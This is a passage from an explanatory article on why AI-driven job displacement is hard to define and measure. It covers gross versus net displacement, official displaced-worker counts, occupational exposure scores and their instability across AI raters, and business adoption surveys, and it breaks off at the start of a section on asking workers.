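# Why there is no agreed way to measure the type, degree and timing of AI-driven displacement

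## What displacement means and what a forecast of it must specify

AI-driven displacement occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over work, decisions or influence that people had. The term grew out of labour economics, where displacement means that machines do what people used to do for pay. Interest in it rose after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and employers began to try such systems on office work. Writers on the long-term risks of AI have also applied the idea to decisions and to political and cultural life.

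AI-driven displacement, unlike unemployment, has no agreed statistical definition. Forecasts of it differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they count different things. One counts tasks, another layoffs, and another the jobs that firms never fill, so two people who expect exactly the same future can publish numbers several times apart.

### Work, decisions and influence

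In the labour market, an AI system displaces people when it does paid work that they did or would otherwise have done. Economists usually treat a job as a list of tasks, such as answering a customer's letter. AI can take over a task without ending the job, so dismissal is only one possible result. The employer may instead shorten hours, leave a vacancy unfilled or give the person other work.

In decision-making, displacement takes the form of delegation, in which an AI system makes or carries out a decision that a person used to make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists product recommendation, trading and logistics as fields where people have already handed some choices to automated systems, and names hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers as candidates. Delegation can occur without a change in job title. A loan officer may keep formal authority,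 the right to decide, but approve whatever the software recommends because the queue leaves no time to review each application. Effective authority, the power to determine the outcome, has then moved to the software, although the bank employs as many loan officers as before.

Influence is the difference that people's choices make to economic, cultural and political outcomes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people exert it explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. They also exert it implicitly, because firms and governments need their labour, taxes and cooperation and so have reason to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, consumers would command fewer resources, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. In the extreme case,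 people would be "disempowered", which Kulveit and colleagues define as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

This argument is based on incentives, not a measured trend, and it relies heavily on the assumption that AI will come to outcompete people in almost every function of society. In one scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy through capital ownership or public transfers while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Output and household income could look healthy even as people lost influence. Researchers have begun to propose measures of human influence, but payroll data do not yet capture it.

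### Type, degree and timing

In the announcement of a US bill on reporting AI's effects on jobs, Representative Sara Jacobs said that "we don't yet know when, how, or to what extent" AI will transform the economy (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*). For displacement, these three unknowns are its timing, type and degree. An imaginary translation agency illustrates how they differ.

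The type of displacement is what AI takes over and how. If the agency has AI translate a contract and a translator then corrects the draft, AI augments her work, meaning that it helps a person who still does the task. If the agency sends the AI version straight to the client, AI automates the task by doing it in her place. *Configuration Work* (2025), a paper on the use of language models at work, lists renewal as another effect that impact studies look for, meaning that new forms of work and skill emerge in response. At the agency, that might be a job checking AI translations for legal errors.

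Degree is the amount of displacement as a share of some total, such as assignments or hours. If AI handles 40 of the agency's 200 monthly assignments, all of them short emails, that is a fifth of the assignments but perhaps a twentieth of the translators' hours.

Timing covers when displacement starts, how fast it happens and when it passes a stated threshold. Suppose the agency buys the software in March, stops commissioning freelancers in September and dismisses its first employee eighteen months later. Two observers could correctly date the start of displacement two years apart, one by the purchase and the other by the dismissal.

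### From capability to employment

AI can reduce employment only if it can do a task, someone uses it for that task, and employers then need fewer people. These steps are worth separating because, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, technical capability, commercial scale and labour-market adjustment arrived at different times in past technological revolutions. Electric motors, for example, spread gradually through factories while firms redesigned their layouts and production processes around them.

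Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, model how automating tasks changes the amount of human work a firm needs. In their model, a task takes a person one paid hour. Using AI instead means paying for computing and for a fraction of an hour, *v*, in which a person reviews and corrects the result. A firm switches only when the computing and the review together cost no more than the hour's wage. If firms switch a share *a* of tasks, the human hours needed for each unit of output fall by (1 − *v*) × *a*. With 30% of tasks automated and a fifth of an hour of review on each, the saving is 24%, not 30%. This saving does not necessarily reduce employment, because firms may sell more once their costs drop, and new firms may hire.

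Displacement also depends on how quickly capability improves. When Esposito and Zhang made computing 50% more efficient overnight, and also made new projects easier to start, paid hours in their model immediately fell by 4.6%. When the same efficiency gain was spread over seven years, the dip was about 0.25%. These are simulations, and the sizes depend on assumptions about how quickly firms can expand, but they are enough to show that there is no fixed rate for converting a gain in capability into a number of jobs.

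People often read a measure of one step as a measure of another. The best-known case is exposure, which scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace how scores from 2023, designed to establish what one language model could help with, became evidence in policy analyses of which workers need protection. They describe such scores as "signals, not forecasts". An occupation can be exposed to AI without anyone in it using AI, and a firm or worker can adopt AI, which counts any use, however little, without anyone losing work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most studies use exposure as a proxy because data on actual use by occupation remain scarce. The report adds that tests of AI on realistic work tasks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages.

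It is also a mistake to conclude from steady employment that AI cannot do the work. Esposito and Zhang found that US industries more exposed to language models showed no distinct pattern of job creation or loss through the first quarter of 2026. Their model predicts this result if adoption is slow, but they acknowledge that the same result would appear if AI had no effect on payrolls.

### Gross and net displacement

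Gross displacement is the work lost to AI, and net displacement is that loss minus the new work AI creates. The standard account of these two sides comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks at which people have a comparative advantage raise the demand for labour again, which they call the reinstatement effect. Productivity growth also matters, since cheaper production can increase demand for the work that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow employment growth of the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred both effects from industry-level data rather than by tracking individual tasks.

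A stable total can therefore hide large changes. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) notes that headcount may stay the same while separations, hours, wages and the allocation of tasks all change. A total can also hide opposite flows, as it did in the US while computers spread. By Esposito and Zhang's count, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms lost almost a million a year on net. The published national total showed only a gain of 1.80 million a year. Someone who tracked only established firms would have reported a decline that the total did not show, though the figures do not prove that computers caused either flow.

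Esposito and Zhang propose combining the two sides in a "net reinstatement ratio", which divides paid hours in additional activities by paid hours displaced from established production. A ratio above one means that new work outweighs the loss. The displaced hours are harder to measure because nobody worked them, so calculating them requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

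Historical figures that Esposito and Zhang supply as a benchmark show how much the choice of baseline affects the result. Job titles added between 1990 and 2018 accounted for an estimated 20.1% of US labour in 2018. The ratio of this new work to lost work is 1.09, roughly a balance, when losses are counted in occupations that failed to keep pace with total employment. It rises to 2.92 when losses are counted in occupations that shrank outright. Both ratios come from the same records, and Esposito and Zhang warn that neither isolates the effect of automation.

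Delays in recording new work add a further error. New work often begins as a founder's unpaid time or a contractor's invoices and reaches payroll statistics only later. With an average delay of one to three years, a true fall of 0.23% in simulated paid hours would appear in the statistics as a fall of 0.6% to 1.0%. Early measurements will therefore tend to overstate net displacement, at least where new work does follow.

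### The official definition of a displaced worker

The United States has counted displaced workers since 1984. Every second January, interviewers add questions to a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) defines displaced workers as wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, because there was not enough work for them, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. The headline figure covers only those who had worked for the employer for at least three years.

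By that measure, 3.3 million people lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). That was 746,000 more than in the period from 2021 to 2023, and 66.1% of the 3.3 million had work again by January 2026. Including people with shorter service brings the total to 7.4 million, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. The count is gross, so it includes people who have since found new jobs.

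The displaced worker survey measures a particular kind of job loss well, but it is a poor measure of AI-driven displacement because technology is not among the reasons respondents can give. The share of long-serving displaced workers who said their position or shift was abolished rose from 37.5% in the 2024 survey to about 44% in 2026. This rise is not enough to show an effect of AI, since employers also abolish positions when they merge departments, move work abroad or run short of money.

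The larger gap is that the survey misses people who never lost a job by its definition. A graduate whom no firm hires has no lost job to report. Someone whose week is cut from 40 hours to 25, or who keeps the same job at lower pay, is still employed. The definition excludes all self-employed people, including freelance translators who lose their commissions. It also excludes an employee who resigns for private reasons, even if the employer then gives her work to an AI system. On the two-year schedule, the next survey would be in January 2028, so losses during 2026 will not appear in this series before then.

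### A worked example

A hypothetical firm employs 100 full-time customer-support staff and introduces an AI system that takes over 30% of enquiries. The firm lays off 5 people, does not replace 10 others who leave voluntarily, and hires 4 people to supervise the AI. It also cuts the hours of the remaining staff by the equivalent of 3 full-time posts. Without AI, the business would have grown and would now employ 110 people. We assume here that AI caused all these changes, which real investigators cannot do.

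| Measure | Calculation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 5 | 5 people |
| Fall in headcount | 5 + 10 − 4 | 11 people |
| Fall in full-time equivalents | 11 + 3 | 14 posts |
| Headcount against the counterfactual | 110 − 89 | 21 people |
| Enquiries | share that AI handles | 30% |

All five answers are correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would count the 5 people laid off, and fewer in its headline figure if some had served less than three years. A local official worried about office jobs in the town would care about the 11, or about the 21 if school-leavers had been hoping for jobs from the growth. Counting hours as well as heads gives another figure. Ordinary support work now occupies 82 full-time equivalents, compared with 110 in the counterfactual, a gross loss of 28. The 4 supervisors reduce this to a net loss of 24. The firm's net reinstatement ratio would be 4 divided by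 28, or one seventh.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner had to make the same choices in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill they introduced in November 2025. It would require covered employers to report each quarter how many people they laid off, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they left unfilled because of it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). The invented firm would report its 5 layoffs, 4 hires and 10 empty posts, but not the 10 posts it never created, because the bill covers only unfilled positions that somebody held during the previous quarter.

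According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a draft of California's SB 951 defined "technological displacement" differently, as layoffs caused entirely by AI or other automation, and covered a permanent end to hiring for an occupation separately. Under that definition, the firm displaced 5 people, and only if AI was the sole cause of their layoffs. Legislators amended the bill before it became law in September 2026, so the definitions in force may differ.

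These numbers don't show who now decides refunds. The AI might answer routine questions and pass every refund request to an employee, recommend decisions that a supervisor approves with a click hundreds of times a day, or pay or refuse refunds on its own. The table would be identical in each case. It also doesn't show whether customers' complaints still reach a person with the power to change the refund rules, which is a small example of influence.

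### What the forecast has to fix in advance

Suppose someone had predicted that AI would displace 20% of this firm's support work by the end of the year. The prediction was correct if displacement is measured by enquiries, but wrong if it is measured by layoffs (5%), headcount (11%) or full-time equivalents (14%). If it is measured against the counterfactual, the result depends on the denominator. The firm has 21 fewer staff than it would otherwise have had, which is 21% of the 100 it had originally and 19% of the 110 it would have had. A forecaster who could choose the measure and denominator afterwards could claim success or excuse failure.

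To prevent this, the forecaster must state beforehand whether the claim concerns work, decisions or influence, and in what unit. For labour, that means choosing whether to count tasks, hours, posts or people, and whether the figure is gross or net. The forecast also needs a population, a denominator, a starting point, a threshold and a date. It needs resolution criteria too, which are written rules for judging whether it was right, including which data to use. Instead of "AI will displace a fifth of support work", a forecaster could write "Full-time-equivalent support staff at this firm, AI supervisors included, will number 80 or fewer on 31 December, according to its payroll", which anyone with the payroll can check.

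A displacement forecast that doesn't mention cause could come true because of a recession, even if AI played no part. Adding "because of AI" brings the forecast closer to what people want to know, but makes it depend on a counterfactual nobody can observe: what would have happened without AI. The forecaster can then either use an observable proxy and state what it leaves out, or name in advance the method for estimating the counterfactual and accept that another method might have led to a different conclusion about whether the forecast came true.

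## Scoring which occupations AI could affect

A researcher can calculate an exposure score for every occupation before any firm has bought AI software. The score is meant to show which occupations AI could change and how much of their work it could affect, and both results depend heavily on how the researcher builds the score.

### From a task list to a score

Scores usually start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists the tasks in each occupation and draws on surveys of workers about how they do them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team mostly from OpenAI, introduced the best-known score, which uses a version of O\*NET with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks.

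Each task then needs a rating. Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from human annotators and, separately, from the language model GPT-4. The economist Michael Webb's score, published in 2020, rates a task as more exposed the more its description overlaps with the text of AI patents.

Finally, the researcher combines the task ratings into a score for the occupation. The score is *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, where *r* is a task's rating, *w* is its weight, and the weights sum to one. Equal weights count a task done every morning the same as one done twice a year. Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and they acknowledge that ignoring a task's relative importance produces some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights tasks by their share of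 working time, estimated from O\*NET's survey answers on how often workers do each one.

The scores also depend on the level of detail. O\*NET uses the same broad activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for a casino cashier who cashes customers' cheques and an online merchant who emails order confirmations. The cashier does this in person and the merchant does it entirely on a computer, so a single rating for the activity will be wrong for at least one of them.

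### Why 47% of jobs became 9%

A dispute that predates language models shows how much estimates depend on the unit that researchers rate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps over the next decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those labels and nine O\*NET characteristics, such as finger dexterity and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk and counted everyone employed in them.

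Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in an international survey of adults, about three-quarters of these clerks did some group work or had face-to-face contact in their jobs. Arntz and her co-authors used that survey to estimate each worker's risk from the tasks they reported. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), they found 38% of US jobs at high risk when they treated everyone in an occupation alike, and 9% when they accounted for differences in workers' tasks.

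The 70% cut-off explains how the change could be so large. In an occupation of 100 people, for example, 25 might do routine work with a 95% probability of automation, while the other 75 have more varied jobs with a 65% probability. The average is 72.5%, so rating the occupation as a whole puts all 100 people at high risk, while rating each person's job separately puts only 25 at high risk.

The gap therefore came mostly from averaging rather than from different opinions of what machines could do. Arntz and her co-authors estimated their model from Frey and Osborne's own risk figures, so the 9% is not an independent check on the original judgements. Any errors in the hand labels would affect both numbers. Both also describe only technical potential.

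### Three scores from one set of ratings

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. This is a narrower test than whether a machine could do a job. Exposure is direct if a chatbot alone is enough. Other tasks are exposed only with extra software built on top of the model, such as a tool that searches a firm's records. The rubric does not distinguish time savings that help workers from those that lead to job losses.

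The three published scores differ only in how they treat software-dependent tasks. *D* is the weighted share of tasks that are directly exposed, and *S* is the share that needs extra software to be exposed. The table applies each formula to an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which 2 are directly exposed, 4 are exposed with extra software and 4 are not exposed. The last two columns give the averages that Eloundou and colleagues found across US occupations.

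| Score | Formula | Ten-task occupation | Average, human ratings | Average, GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (α) | *D* | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta (β) | *D* + 0.5*S* | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Zeta (ζ) | *D* + *S* | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the work disappears. If the ten tasks take equal time, halving the time spent on the two directly exposed tasks saves 10% of the working day, and doing the same for all six exposed tasks saves 30%. The saving could be larger, since halving is only the rubric's minimum.

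The choice of formula affects the headline figures even more. Using the human ratings, about 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed under alpha, and up to 49% had half or more exposed under zeta. The best-known figure, 19% of workers, comes from beta. Task weights can also change the result. If the two directly exposed tasks in the example were core and the other eight supplemental, alpha would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. If the labels were reversed, alpha would fall to 0.11.

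Beta's factor of one half is a convention that Eloundou and colleagues chose to allow for the investment that extra software requires. Mouchel and colleagues replace it with a variable, δ, from 0 to 1. The ten-task occupation then scores 0.2 + 0.4δ and passes a cut-off of 0.5 only if δ is at least 0.75. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value, because δ expresses how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

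They also tested how much this choice matters, using seven AI models and a rubric updated for 2026. When they set δ at one half, the version of their index calibrated to recorded use of the chatbot Claude gave a lower count of exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues' score did. When they set δ at zero, so that only direct exposure counted, it gave a higher one. Part of the reason is probably that their rubric is written for a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software, which moves some tasks from the software-dependent group into the direct one even if the tasks themselves haven't changed.

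### Two scores that ask something else

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, rates tasks by their potential for automation rather than by the time saved. For the ILO's 2025 index (*Generative AI and Jobs*), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues drew a representative sample from the 29,753 tasks in Poland's occupational classification and surveyed 1,640 workers. They combined the workers' answers with expert judgement and used an AI system to extend the ratings to other tasks.

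The ILO then sorts occupations by their average rating and by how much ratings vary between tasks. This distinguishes an occupation with every task rated 0.5 from one with half its tasks rated 0.9 and half rated 0.1, though both average 0.5. Occupations enter the top category only if their average is high and their ratings vary little. The ILO estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the top category. Neither figure is comparable with the 19% for the United States, because the question, the cut-off and the workforce all differ.

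Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a score in 2021 based on abilities rather than tasks. They asked crowdworkers how closely each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, related to 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as memorisation or manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average of those ratings, weighted by each ability's importance to the occupation and the level required. The scores are standardised, so zero is the average occupation and one is a standard deviation above it. They can rank a paralegal against a plumber, but they don't measure what share of either job AI could affect.

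Researchers often put scores on the same scale to compare them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) does this with the Felten score and beta, but cautions that this doesn't make them cover the same range of technologies. Rescaling also removes the average level of exposure, which a forecast of the degree of displacement would need.

### When different AI models rate the same tasks

Human and AI ratings agreed less closely in the original study than the published percentages suggest. Eloundou and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of ratings for direct exposure. But both marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters marking that share at random would agree about three-quarters of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. It was higher for the beta measure, at 0.59, although agreement fell to 66%.

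The human ratings also have weaknesses. The annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and when they rated an activity, they mostly didn't know which occupations it belonged to. In *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), four people independently rated how far each of 200 O\*NET tasks consists of producing a first version of something, and they disagreed substantially.

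Later studies have mostly used the GPT-4 ratings. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, tested how the scores change when a different model does the rating. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and identical O\*NET task descriptions. The three models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels, according to the summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference.

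GPT-4 originally rated economists' work 10% exposed, for example, while GPT-5 rated it just over 50% and Claude 80%, as the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reported. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini rated them much lower, and Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* lists advertising managers and chief executives as similar cases. The models diverged most on supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and least on physical jobs, according to Mint's *Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which jobs are most exposed*. A plausible reason is that the rubric leaves room for interpretation. A factory supervisor's rating will be high if supervising is taken to mean mainly handling schedules and written instructions, and low if it is taken to mean being on the factory floor.

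Even descriptions of the study differ on what its numbers measure. In the working paper's abstract, the 3.6-fold gap is in mean exposure. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin herself in IZA World of Labor, describes 14% and 51% as the shares of occupations with "high direct exposure", which is a different quantity. Northwestern University gives a range of 3% to 51% for occupations at high risk.

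Using the newest model may not resolve the disagreement. GPT-5's ratings were on average about twice GPT-4's. Newer models may have more information about what AI can do, but their training data also include more discussion of where people already use AI, so their ratings may partly reflect adoption. Yin and her co-authors call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure what AI could affect. They recommend that researchers report results from several models, particularly because the choice of rater also changed the results of employment studies based on the scores.

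AI raters do not always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* had models rate something different, how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Three models' scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97, with the main model as the reference, and their averages were close, between 29 and 33 on the index's scale. A more precise question may produce more consistent answers, but those answers could still be wrong, because the three models could make the same errors about what is trainable.

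### Tasks that depend on one another

Adding up the task ratings would be a problem even with better raters. Changing one task's rating changes the total by that task's weight, regardless of how the other tasks are rated. This makes sense if an employer can separate tasks from a job one at a time, but employers often can't.

A job with a higher score can be harder for a firm to cut. A home inspector visits each house and then writes a report. If AI makes nine of her ten tasks faster, her occupation could score 0.9, but the firm would still need a person to visit each house. An insurance clerk whose job scores 0.5 might be at greater risk if the exposed half is a separate batch of paperwork, because the firm could give that batch to AI and merge two posts into one.

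Automating one task can also change how long another takes. If AI drafts the translation of a contract, the translator may need longer to check it because she hasn't yet worked through the source text. Conversely, a receptionist may no longer need to sort out double bookings once AI handles the calendar, even if a rater judged that task unexposed. Adding up tasks can therefore overstate or understate the effect, and the score doesn't show which.

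Eloundou and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They note that some tasks must precede others, and that competent work may involve tacit skills that no task list contains. They write that their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks poorly represent how people do most jobs.

Researchers have found partial remedies. Mouchel and colleagues have each AI model split a task into two to five subtasks and rate the task by the subtask that takes the most time, so a quick, easily automated step can't make a slow physical task look exposed. This addresses dependence within a task, but the index still adds tasks together without accounting for dependence between them. The ILO's measure of variation identifies occupations that mix exposed and unexposed tasks, though it can't show whether a firm could separate those tasks.

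Gan distinguishes execution, which is producing a first version, from evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct. If people learn to evaluate by first doing the work themselves, automating execution today would reduce the supply of competent evaluators, but only years later, when the next cohort reaches senior posts. An exposure score for the senior job would not predict this shortage, because the job's tasks would not have changed. Gan says this prediction remains untested.

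### How far the rankings agree

Defenders of exposure scores often argue that the order of occupations matters more than the exact numbers, which shouldn't be taken literally. If different methods rank roughly the same occupations highest and lowest, the scores presumably reflect something real about the jobs.

There is good evidence that different measures of exposure broadly agree. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements that used fourteen AI models as raters, reports a correlation of 0.79 between its exposure score and the Felten score, although the two were produced very differently. Eloundou and colleagues found that most earlier measures of exposure to technology correlated significantly with their own. Together with wages, those earlier measures explained 60% to 72% of the variation in their score.

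*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. The study had nine AI models from three companies rate the same 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupational group, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their jobs. The correlation between any two models' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model.

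The cut-off for a useful time saving had a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25% to 50% of task time, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs barely changed. The defence therefore holds for identifying which jobs are more exposed, but not for estimating how many are highly exposed.

Even the models' rankings "barely correlate" in the NBER study, according to Northwestern University's account of it. This does not necessarily conflict with Henseke and colleagues' result, because the methods differed. Yin and her co-authors used the original rubric, which requires a single category for each task. Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each category and described the occupational group to the model. When they tried the original rubric, its ratings agreed with the same model's graded ratings at only 0.57, lower than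 any pair among the nine models. Some of the instability in the NBER study may therefore come from requiring a single category for borderline tasks.

Agreement is also weaker for finer comparisons. All nine models in the British study ranked professional and clerical groups above manual ones, and all kept the three lowest-ranked occupations in the bottom eight. They agreed less on the order near the top. Media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th of 78 occupations, partly because the survey included only 34 media professionals. A careers adviser could say that office work is more exposed than construction, but should be much more careful about telling a student to prefer one office profession to another.

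Two exposure scores can agree closely because both separate desk jobs from manual ones, which a researcher could do without any information about AI. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai compared three scores with plain measures of how cognitive or manual an occupation is. He concluded that the Felten score and Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 score largely measure how cognitive an occupation is, whereas Webb's patent-based score does not. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* similarly found a correlation of 0.54 between its exposure score and whether people can do a job from home.

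Even that broad order differs between scores from different periods. Earlier measures of computerisation and automation rated lower-paid workers in routine jobs as more exposed, as *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) explains, while recent ones give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. Eloundou and colleagues found that measures of routine manual work and of exposure to robots correlated negatively with their own measure. Both the older and newer scores may be right, since they cover different technologies, but an occupation's rank can change with the technology being scored.

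Agreement between the scores also doesn't answer the objection about interdependent tasks. Eloundou and colleagues add up tasks and Felten and his co-authors add up abilities, so both scores would miss the inspector's indispensable visit even if they correlated perfectly. Henseke and colleagues make the same point about AI raters. Averaging the ratings of nine models reduces errors specific to one model but leaves any error that all nine share, and the ratings alone can't show whether such an error exists.

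The obvious outside check on exposure scores is recorded use of AI. In a nationally representative US survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that the scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks. Use is an imperfect standard, because cost or habit may lead a firm to have people do tasks that AI could do. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that scores built from a chatbot's logs also partly reflect which occupations that product attracts.

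Because the score levels are unstable, Henseke and colleagues use only each job's percentile in the ranking and repeat every analysis with all nine raters. This is sensible for comparing groups of workers, but percentiles cannot measure the degree or timing of displacement. If AI improved until every job's score doubled, each job's percentile would stay the same.

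## Measuring how much AI is used and whether it replaces or assists

Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The range is this wide even though adoption should be easier to measure than exposure, because researchers can ask firms whether they use AI instead of judging what it could do for them. Establishing whether AI replaces or assists people is harder still. The evidence comes mainly from employers' survey answers and records of chatbot conversations, which count different things.

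### Why adoption estimates range from 9% to 78%

The 9% is the US Census Bureau's average for 2025 from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers. The 78% comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed senior executives for a collaboration between three central banks and a university. Ramp, an expense management company, publishes a figure in between, based on which of its customers pay for AI services.

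| Source | What makes a firm an AI user | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Uses AI in producing goods or services | 10% (September 2025) |
| Census Bureau, new question | Uses AI in any business function | 17% (November 2025) |
| Ramp | Pays for AI models, platforms or tools | 26% (January 2025), 48% (February 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Uses language models to generate text | 54% |
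| Yotzov and colleagues | Uses any AI-related technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles | 78% |

The last two figures come from the same survey, so the 24-point difference between them is due to the definition alone. A definition can also fail when respondents don't know what their software contains. A bookkeeper whose accounting program uses machine learning to sort receipts may honestly say that she doesn't use AI.

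Part of the gap may come from who answers, since an executive may know about uses of AI that a junior employee filling in a government form does not. Goldschlag doubts that this explains much, because an analysis of the Census answers by type of respondent found that it could account for only a modest difference. In small firms the boss is more likely to fill in the form, yet only about 18% of small firms reported using AI in early 2026. The mix of firms sampled probably matters more. Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and its index misses firms that use only free chatbots. The Census sample is designed to be representative, but only 10% to 15% of firms respond.

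Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the measured rate of AI use also depends on whether each firm counts equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to extra AI questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

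The weighted figure measures the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI, which can be much higher than the share who use it themselves. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one firm has 110, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI and 55% of employees work for a firm that does. If only 11 people at the large firm use it, they make up 5.5% of all employees.

Because these surveys count any use as adoption, they treat a firm that asks a chatbot for one advertising slogan the same as one that uses AI to answer every customer call. Of the AI-using firms in the Census data, 57% used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the form. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, which has the highest adoption figure, around 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

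### The Census Bureau changes its question

From autumn 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". This wording excluded a builder who used a chatbot only to write advertisements, or a factory that used one only to organise tax records. According to the Economic Innovation Group, adoption by this measure rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In early November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any business function", and the figure was 17.3%.

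Real growth between September and November probably explains little of that jump. The old figure had been rising by less than 0.3 percentage points a month, which would have added about half a point over two months. Unless adoption accelerated just as the wording changed, nearly all of the remaining increase must come from firms that already used AI in ways the old question left out.

The new series has risen slowly since then. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a rate of 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. From December to May, adoption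 increased among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

Joining the Census figures from before and after the question was rewritten would show adoption more than quadrupling, from 4.6% to 19.8%, in under two and a half years. But the old measure only slightly more than doubled in 20 months, and the new one rose by about 2.5 points in six months. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not make them comparable with the new ones, because back-office use may have grown at a different pace from use in production. A forecast made in the summer of 2025 that the Census figure would pass 15% by the end of the year would have been correct only because the question changed.

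The European Union and Israel adopted broader wording before the United States did. Davis (2024) pointed out in *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* that the EU's official survey of firms had already asked about AI in a variety of business processes, including human resources and recruitment, and that Israel's statistical agency had asked similar questions. The American questions at the time covered only the production of goods and services, so an employer that used AI to screen job applicants but not to make its product would count as an adopter in the EU survey but not in the US one. Differences between the two surveys' results before November 2025 therefore partly reflected differences in their questions.

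### Asking workers

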